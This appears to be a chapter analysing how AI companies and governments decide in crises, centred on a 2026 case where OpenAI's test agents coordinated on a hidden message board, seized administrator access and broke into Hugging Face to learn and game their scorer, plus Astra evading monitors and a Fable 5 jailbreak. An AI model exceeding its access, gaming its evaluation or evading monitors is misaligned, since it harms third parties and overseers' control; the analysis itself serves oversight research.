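The evidence for both theories comes largely from case studies. Mintz and Wayne's *The Polythink Syndrome* covers eleven national security decisions, including American policy before the September 11 attacks and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Several went badly, and we can't tell from a collection weighted toward failures how often divided groups decide well. The evidence for groupthink has a similar problem, since a careful group can take a reasonable gamble and lose. Brulé and colleagues add that most research on groupthink concerns the United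 States, which has an unusual system of presidential advisers.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy as a way to get the benefits of disagreement without the paralysis. The leader has advisers argue openly for different options, moderates the debate and then chooses. George and Eric Stern thought this would work best when the advisers really disagree, no adviser has better information or more staff than the others, the leader keeps a close eye on the argument, and nobody has to rush.

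At an AI company, one executive might argue for a pause, another for restoring the old model and a third for continuing with closer monitoring. Each would get the same test results and help from engineers. The chief executive would hide any preference until the end, since advisers who can guess it may stop looking for a better option.

Kennedy's ExCom met some of George's conditions, since its members had real disagreements and most of a week to decide. But they did not have equal resources, because they depended on the Air Force's own estimate of what an air strike would require. A safety team could be in the same position if only the product team can work out what a pause would cost.

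The condition about time is harder to meet because crisis decisions involve time pressure by definition. A company can do some of the work before a crisis by choosing the advocates, deciding who gets access to what, and rehearsing with an invented case. Even then, multiple advocacy depends on a leader who is willing to decide, and without one it could turn into polythink.

### Do groups correct their members' mistakes?

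Multiple advocacy assumes that a well-run group can overcome its members' errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested part of this assumption in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three large experiments with volunteers. They examined whether deciding in groups reduced three biases that tend to make foreign policy more aggressive.

Prospect theory describes people's willingness to take risks when facing a loss. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that somebody caused a harm on purpose.

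Groups were as biased as individuals. Whether a group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as groups of similar people, and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer suggested that group deliberation probably wouldn't have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take further risks after the invasion of Ukraine went worse than planned.

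Two of the biases push an AI company toward carrying on. Executives who feel behind may gamble on a suspect model, and they may dismiss a call for a pause because it came from a competitor. The intentionality bias could easily have the opposite effect, since people who are quick to see a plan behind an accident may also be quick to see one behind a model's odd behavior and shut the model down.

The results suggest that models other than bargaining can also explain groups. If a group has the same biases as its members, an analyst can sometimes treat it as a single person, though a biased one rather than the perfectly rational one in Model I. Bendor and Hammond's argument allows for this, because they treat whether a group is united and whether it is rational as separate questions.

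But the experiments are a weak test of groupthink, because volunteers don't have years of loyalty to protect or a boss who can ruin their careers.

Groups may also be slower than individuals to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues had people, alone or in groups, judge how determined an adversary was, and then gave them new information. Groups started with a higher estimate of the adversary's resolve and revised it less.

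This could matter a great deal for a lab that waits for a test. In the earlier example, the rational lab gained by waiting a week only because it would pause if the test came back bad. If the group has already decided that the strange behavior is a harmless bug and carries on whatever the test shows, the average cost of waiting rises from 7 to 12. That is more than the cost of pausing at once, which is 10.

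### From volunteers to executives

Students and members of the public are much easier to recruit for experiments than cabinet ministers, but some evidence suggests they make poor substitutes. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave military officers and American university students the same counterterrorism problem. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while over 90% of the officers recommended action. The officers were also more inclined than the students to accept an option that was good enough rather than search for the best one.

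Kertzer reached a more encouraging conclusion in 2022 from experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment varied something, such as the wording of a problem, and measured how much people's answers changed. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, Kertzer found that the effect differed between elites and ordinary people in only 19 of 162 cases, or about 12%.

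Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked this work. They dropped 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, such as placebos, and combined similar ones. The share in which elites and the public differed rose to 23%, so the two groups still looked alike in most comparisons. The more serious problem was that only about 30 of the treatments clearly affected either group. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look the same, but this isn't evidence that they think the same way.

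The public responded differently from elites to 19 (63%) of the 30 changes that clearly moved elites. That share is probably too high, because selecting cases where elites moved also favors cases where, by chance, they moved more than the public. The true share is likely between 12% and 63%.

Experience in politics doesn't seem to remove biases. PoliSciData's *Politicians Not Immune* summarizes experiments on serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They were at least as prone as citizens to several common errors. One was escalation, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent on it. A company that has just paid for an enormous training run would be an obvious candidate for this error.

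Some of the best evidence comes from real officials. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used software to estimate how hawkish 1,134 participants were. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even after the analysis controlled for the president's own views. This weakens Krasner's claim that the leader's values explain most of what happens. It also fits Schub's finding that job titles predict recommendations poorly, since the advisers' general attitude to force mattered here.

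Together these studies suggest that experiments are better at revealing the direction of a bias than at predicting how often a particular group will choose a particular option. If volunteers take more risks when they feel behind, executives may well do the same, but knowing that 30% of volunteers chose to pause is almost no help in predicting how often a lab would. Applying findings about politicians and officers to AI executives requires a further extrapolation, and people who found AI companies are presumably more comfortable with risk than most. A lab could test whether its own managers show this bias by running an inexpensive emergency exercise in which half of them first see a chart where the company leads and the other half see one where it trails.

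## Choice or routine: OpenAI's response to its agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI provided a real case of how an AI company responds when its own systems misbehave, which experiments with volunteers can't show. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task by itself. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability.

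OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Each time the work continued, once after a two-day interruption.

### What people at OpenAI knew and did

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

| Date | What staff had learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An agent was leaving messages for other agents, and agents were using the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
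| **June 27** | An alert about scanning of the internal network came from an ExploitGym run, which was also using an internal server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| **July 5–6** | The server had crashed, and there were signs of administrator-level tampering | Took the server offline, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it |
| **July 7** | The repairs were in place | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
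| **July 17** | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| **July 19–20** | An alert about unusual use of credentials led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| **July 21** | OpenAI's models were responsible | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8. From July 11 to 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, did a smaller part.

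Two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also studied the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

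### Was continuing in June a reasonable bet?

A Model I analyst can make a decent case for letting the test continue on June 27. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing is usually harmless. The responders apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before. Staff also acted more forcefully as the evidence grew stronger, as one would expect from a rational actor. They let the run continue in June, took a server offline on July 5 and blocked the whole test on July 20.

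The earlier formula for a rational lab gives a rough threshold for when OpenAI should have stopped the test. Rivals can be left out here, because a rival's accident wouldn't have reduced OpenAI's losses from its own. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Assuming, as a guess, that stopping the test for a few days would have cost $100,000, OpenAI should have stopped if the chance of a break-in was above 2.5% on the lower estimate, or about 0.7% on the higher one. Counting the harm to Hugging Face and the later delays to training would lower the threshold further.

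Someone who had seen only the June alert might reasonably have put the risk below that. But a month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and anyone who knew both facts would have struggled to call a break-in very unlikely.

The message board had also spoiled the test, because OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do on its own and the responders had just discovered that agents were sharing notes. OpenAI would have had a reason to stop even if it had cared only about good data.

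OpenAI's responders identified the message board on June 27, but its existence was still not apparent to the leaders handling the July 5 incident. A defender of Model I could use Bendor and Hammond's distinction between being united and being well informed to argue that OpenAI was united and rational but poorly informed. But an analyst can explain why the leaders lacked the responders' knowledge only by asking how information moved inside the company, which is the kind of question Model I is meant to avoid.

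### An alarm in a familiar category

Model II predicts that staff will treat a new kind of problem as the nearest familiar kind. The June alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and the responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. That would have settled whether an outsider had broken in, the usual question about such an alert. Whether the agents were pursuing aims that nobody intended was a separate question, probably for a different team. OpenAI more or less concedes this when it writes that agents' behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories."

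The first full response came after an ordinary crash. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5, and a rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours later. They also closed the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. This was a sensible way to deal with a hacked server. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI's account describes no attempt at that point to find out why its agents had attacked the server, and the tests restarted with the same research model.

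Shutting down that model took much longer. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model's family, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model itself. On July 29 it shut down one more version it had missed. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests of a given type across the company, which suggests that responders had no equally good tool in July. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, because investigators needed to preserve evidence. Still, Model II predicts that an organization will be slower at an unfamiliar task like this nine-day shutdown than at a familiar repair, which took OpenAI an evening.

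OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on July 17 is an even better example of routine. A company normally asks whether its own data is safe when it hears that a supplier has been hacked. OpenAI asked the same question, and so treated itself as a possible victim of an attack by its own agents.

Monitoring also followed older priorities. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The software did not cover these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

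This explanation is incomplete because OpenAI hasn't published the instructions its on-call staff had in June. If those instructions required them to stop any test that reached into the internal network, the staff departed from the routine, and Model II would be wrong about the most important decision before the break-in.

### Whom did the on-call staff advise?

Under Model III, somebody wanted the tests to continue and had the influence to get their way. One possible motive is that a stalled test might delay a launch, since OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before its release. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the trade-off between safety and speed when it tightened security in July, describing the new controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity." Restarting the tests two days after finding administrator-level tampering also looks hasty.

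OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, no product manager and no argument between people who wanted to stop and people who didn't. The tests stopped from July 5 to 7 without any reported dispute. If powerful people had been protecting the tests, one would expect some sign of resistance.

The account also leaves out the facts that would show whether OpenAI's response was a choice or a routine. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping wasn't required, but doesn't say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped the run themselves. It doesn't identify who approved the July 7 restart. It promises to clarify "decision rights" over pausing and restarting, which implies they were unclear before.

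The most informative missing details might be those about the sighting in late May. OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the agents or say whether the team told anyone. If the team sent a warning and a manager with a stake in the training run set it aside, Model III would explain a good deal. If the team had nowhere to send a warning, the explanation is Model II.

Outside investigators can't fill this gap, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from July 7 to 13. That period covers the attack but leaves out the May sighting, the June advice and the July 5 response. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, so the public now knows much more about why agents joined the attack than about why people let the test continue. Two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions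 about the incident, and Fortune (2026) reports that he said the company was still investigating.

OpenAI's shorter account from August 26 doesn't mention the June 27 advice, but it goes further than the technical report in one respect. It concedes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical report concedes only that they "could have." This one-word difference is very weak evidence of bargaining, although lawyers and engineers do argue over such wording and outside lawyers helped manage the response.

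Krasner's warning that leaders find bureaucratic explanations convenient applies here too. Almost all the evidence for Model II comes from OpenAI, and unclear procedures are less embarrassing than a manager who ignored a warning. Model II is still the best explanation of the June decision on the public evidence. It accounts for the information lost between June 27 and July 5, and for the July 17 inquiry, which a company trying to look good would hardly have invented. Another on-call engineer might have given different advice, but probably would not have known what a different team had seen in May either.

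### The August halt

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume case by case.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

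On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs, tests and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

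The halt makes sense as a rational choice. The break-in and the Astra tests both raised the estimated danger, and OpenAI stopped the riskiest work while keeping much of the rest. It gave safety research priority in the move to new, more secure systems. It also accepted a substantial burden, since monitoring alone takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

OpenAI paused with no sign that its main rival, Anthropic, would follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. In February, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to pause, on the grounds that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).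 OpenAI's decision doesn't contradict Model I, because a partial halt of two weeks concedes little, but a company that cared only about the race would not have paused.

OpenAI's own explanation is closer to Model II. Its framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level, and it presented the slowdown of Astra as an application of that rule. The framework can explain why some Astra work stayed on hold after August 7, but apparently not why training stopped. By August 18 OpenAI was describing the wider two-week pause in the past tense, so that pause probably began by August 4, at least two days before the finding about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, also told a security conference in the week of the finding that OpenAI had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

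The break-in is a more likely cause. OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Two weeks later it wrote that after the incident it had paused certain training to make its systems more secure. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, as the company often repeats. But on July 19 a different model from the same family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own server, which was a good reason to be careful with Astra before testing was finished.

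The Critical label came rather late. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts already saw the break-in as a sign of Critical ability. An attack on Hugging Face by agents whose only instruction was to solve a test sounds like the second part of the framework's definition. Yet Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, so it never gave the label to the research model that led the attack. Model II easily explains this if OpenAI assigns labels after a formal set of tests, mostly to models on their way to customers, because a real break-in wasn't one of those tests.

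OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by the time it announced the halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Revising an old plan in light of experience is reasonable, but it also lets people inside the company bargain over what the next version will require.

The halt could easily be a resultant as well. Some training stopped for two weeks and the largest run stopped for longer, while products were largely unaffected. Several executives with different aims might have settled on this arrangement, but one careful person might also have chosen it.

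The participants had changed since June. On-call staff gave the advice on June 27. By August, executives were receiving regular reports, outside advisers were checking the findings, and the board's safety committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI had also told the White House about its plan to delay Astra. Under Model III, a change like this can alter the decision, but the evidence of danger had also become much stronger, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

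The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the halt to reporters and called for tools to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries. Pachocki had signed the staff letter on pacing three weeks earlier, so the view was probably sincere. But OpenAI's posts attribute the decision only to "we," so it isn't clear that Pachocki made it. The framework may still have helped whoever argued for caution by giving them a public commitment to point to, like Kennedy's promise over Cuba.

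### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under a new rule in the August 18 announcement, OpenAI's monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it, but under the new rule a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show it is harmless. The rule also creates a new action channel by bringing safety and research staff into a decision that security staff might otherwise make alone.

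The change could shorten the response by several hours. On July 19, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and an agent created a new administrator account on OpenAI's server at 16:48. If staff had received a page at 12:03 and followed the new rule, they would have paused the test by 12:33, more than four hours before the agent created the account.

It is much less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on June 27. The responders worked out where the alert came from, and they might have called it a false alarm because hacking is expected in a hacking test. The rule's effect depends largely on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in late August. The rule also relies on people to carry it out, although OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

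Model II predicts that the new system will work best on incidents like the one in July. Model III predicts that researchers who keep losing runs to false alarms will press for a narrower definition of "severe." OpenAI could make both predictions testable by publishing the number of severe alerts each month, how many led to a pause, and any changes to the definition.

### How OpenAI came to release Astra

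On August 26 OpenAI wrote that it was working on clearer rules about who could approve restarting a run. Two days later it restarted the large training run, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which doesn't identify who approved the restart. On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after first announcing its concern.

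The case for release rested partly on better test results. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

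OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. This weakens the argument for release, because monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. It also makes Astra's good test results harder to trust, though Astra evaded the monitors only when testers had set it up to do so. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

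A rational company could have released Astra on this evidence if it thought limited access and monitoring made the remaining risk small enough. The decision also fits Model II. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough, so a Critical rating tends to start a program of safety work that ends in a launch. Under Model III, the limits on access look like a compromise between people who wanted to launch and people who wanted to wait, but OpenAI has published nothing about such a disagreement.

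The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had the formal power to intervene. OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024 and authorized it to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Its four members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and the committee's chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators in California and Delaware later made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

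After the break-in, OpenAI regularly briefed the committee on the new security controls. But its announcements of the Astra finding, the training halt and the planned release don't mention the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra's. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added an alignment researcher to the committee on September 9, too late to affect the release.

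The committee may have questioned Astra's safeguards closely and been satisfied, or it may have raised no objection. It was probably better informed than the board of 2023, because it received regular briefings and OpenAI had brought in outside experts, but the briefings came from the managers whose decisions it was supposed to check. Minutes showing what the committee asked for, and whether management changed anything as a result, would be much better evidence of its influence than its formal powers are.

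Later in September, OpenAI held back a follow-up model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is evidence against the most cynical version of Model III, in which the people who want to launch always win.

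## One government or many officials: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its tests and when to release Astra. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline three days after their release.

Officials believed that people could trick one of the models into helping with cyberattacks. Nobody suggested that the model was misaligned or had aims of its own. The episode was still a crisis decision, because officials chose within about a day what to do with a possibly dangerous system, on evidence that the company disputed. A warning about a misaligned model would probably reach many of the same offices, with much the same legal powers. The case is a poorer guide to whether a shutdown would work, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company that built it even when customers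 can't use it.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it. They got access through a program called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stricter safeguards against hacking.

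Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The next morning Bessent discussed it with White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

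Accounts of what happened next differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. An official says in the same article that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model.

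At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

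### What the two sides dispute

Whether the government had approved Fable 5 depends partly on what counts as approval. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, and CEPA, a think tank, writes that the government had reviewed and cleared the model. But a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and the government did not object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes joint testing of the safeguards but does not mention approval.

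Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honor an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order called for a voluntary testing program that did not exist yet. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball, points out that the order also expressly disclaimed any power to require licenses. It seems safest to claim only that nobody objected. Because there was no procedure for approving a model, government testers could have thought Fable 5 was ready, while senior officials might not have realized that anyone was treating their silence as consent.

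The second dispute is about whether the government meant to shut the models down completely. Later reporting more or less confirms that it did. The government's letter restricted only foreigners' access, and Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models for everybody. But according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the letter meant taking the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. The ultimatum earlier that day had also demanded that both models come down.

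The two sides also disagree about whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but outside security experts also said in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that its researchers had simply asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask.

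An administration official answered that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Both sides could be right, since a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a dangerous one, which is more worrying when the model is better at hacking. But the official's argument doesn't fit well with an earlier statement by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who according to Ball had described GPT-5.5 as about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. A US official told Axios that the government had tested the jailbreak itself, but Axios doesn't report the results. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

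### One cautious government

The government seems to have reversed itself twice in a month. It let Anthropic release the models, forced the company to withdraw them and then allowed them back. A Model I analyst can explain all three decisions without assuming that anyone's aims changed.

Suppose the government thinks that a shutdown does 10 units of harm a day and that leaving a seriously flawed model online does 100. It should order a shutdown whenever it puts the chance of a serious flaw above 10%. If its estimate was 5% on June 9, 20% after Amazon's warning and 5% again after the tests and repairs, a consistent government would have left the model online, ordered a shutdown and then lifted it, as this one did. Officials could also reverse a shutdown, unlike a successful attack on a bank.

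A shutdown probably does more harm the longer it lasts. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, explains that strict controls deprive American companies of revenue and encourage foreign customers to find or build alternatives. A rational government would therefore stop a suspect model quickly but also be anxious to restore it.

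The order's scope is harder to explain. The flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, so it was not an obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations. Officials must have had another worry about Mythos 5, and Albergotti reports that they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Bendor and Hammond would accept that a government can have two aims, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

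The shutdown also hurt security, because American companies and allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the ban on foreign employees could even have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on a repair. It seems more likely that officials overlooked some of this in a hurried afternoon than that they weighed it all and thought the danger was worse.

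Some criticism of the order as incoherent is weaker. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a presidential memorandum in early June said no company should be able to cut off an AI system that US national security staff depend on. A week later the government made Anthropic do that to America's allies. This may be bad diplomacy, but a single selfish actor could easily want both a guaranteed supply of AI for itself and control over everyone else's.

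### Why it was an export control

Export law is an odd way to take a product away from Americans. Model II offers a simple explanation: the Commerce Department had an export procedure ready, and the government had no procedure for recalling an AI model.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period usually required for a new rule, and the bureau had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the bureau's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. These two procedures were enough to turn a limit on foreigners' access into a shutdown, because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign.

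The letter looks as if it was adapted from another purpose. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted people from every foreign country. It also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had. The Biden administration had planned a separate export category for AI model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, so the department had fewer ready-made options.

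Routine doesn't fully explain the order, because the Commerce Department went beyond its own past practice. It had treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and a customer who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover such use. If the bureau's staff had followed precedent, they might well have told Lutnick that the department had no power to issue the order.

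Model II, combined with one official's goal, therefore best explains the choice of instrument. Lutnick wanted the models offline, and this was the one tool his department already had that would work by Friday night. He had to misuse it somewhat, and the foreign employees and allied governments lost access because of how the tool was designed.

OpenAI's experience the same month supports this reading. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 widely, so officials could get what they wanted with a request. The request also weakens the claim that the government cared only about Anthropic, although officials may have been politer to a company they liked better.

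### The Pentagon's label and the NSA

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department for months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates, taken from a court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had never applied that label to an American company.

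Courts have disagreed about whether the supply chain risk designation was lawful. In August a federal judge in California ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel decision made under a different law. The majority wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do some national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

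Meanwhile, part of the Defense Department was apparently using an Anthropic model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19, citing two anonymous sources, that the department's National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. One of the sources said that others in the department were using it too. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) repeated the story but could not verify it, so it is not independent confirmation.

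The timing makes the story more significant. The March order allowed 180 days for removal, so it isn't surprising that some old Anthropic software was still running in April. But Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview until April, so the NSA probably adopted a new Anthropic product after its parent department had banned the company. The NSA judged Anthropic's repairs in June, which makes the report more believable but doesn't confirm it, since testing a model's safeguards is different from using the model for everyday work.

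If the report is right, even the Defense Department was not a unitary actor. Its lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while its intelligence agency was using one of them. A united department could have made an exception for a uniquely useful model, and perhaps somebody did. But Axios' sources describe disagreement. Some defense officials insisted that nobody could trust Anthropic, while others in the administration wished the fight would end so they could use its models.

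### Why a minor jailbreak was enough

Model I explains why officials acted quickly once they believed there was a serious threat. It is less helpful in explaining why they believed this so readily, based on a report that many experts thought was minor. Who heard the warning and what had happened in the previous few weeks help explain that.

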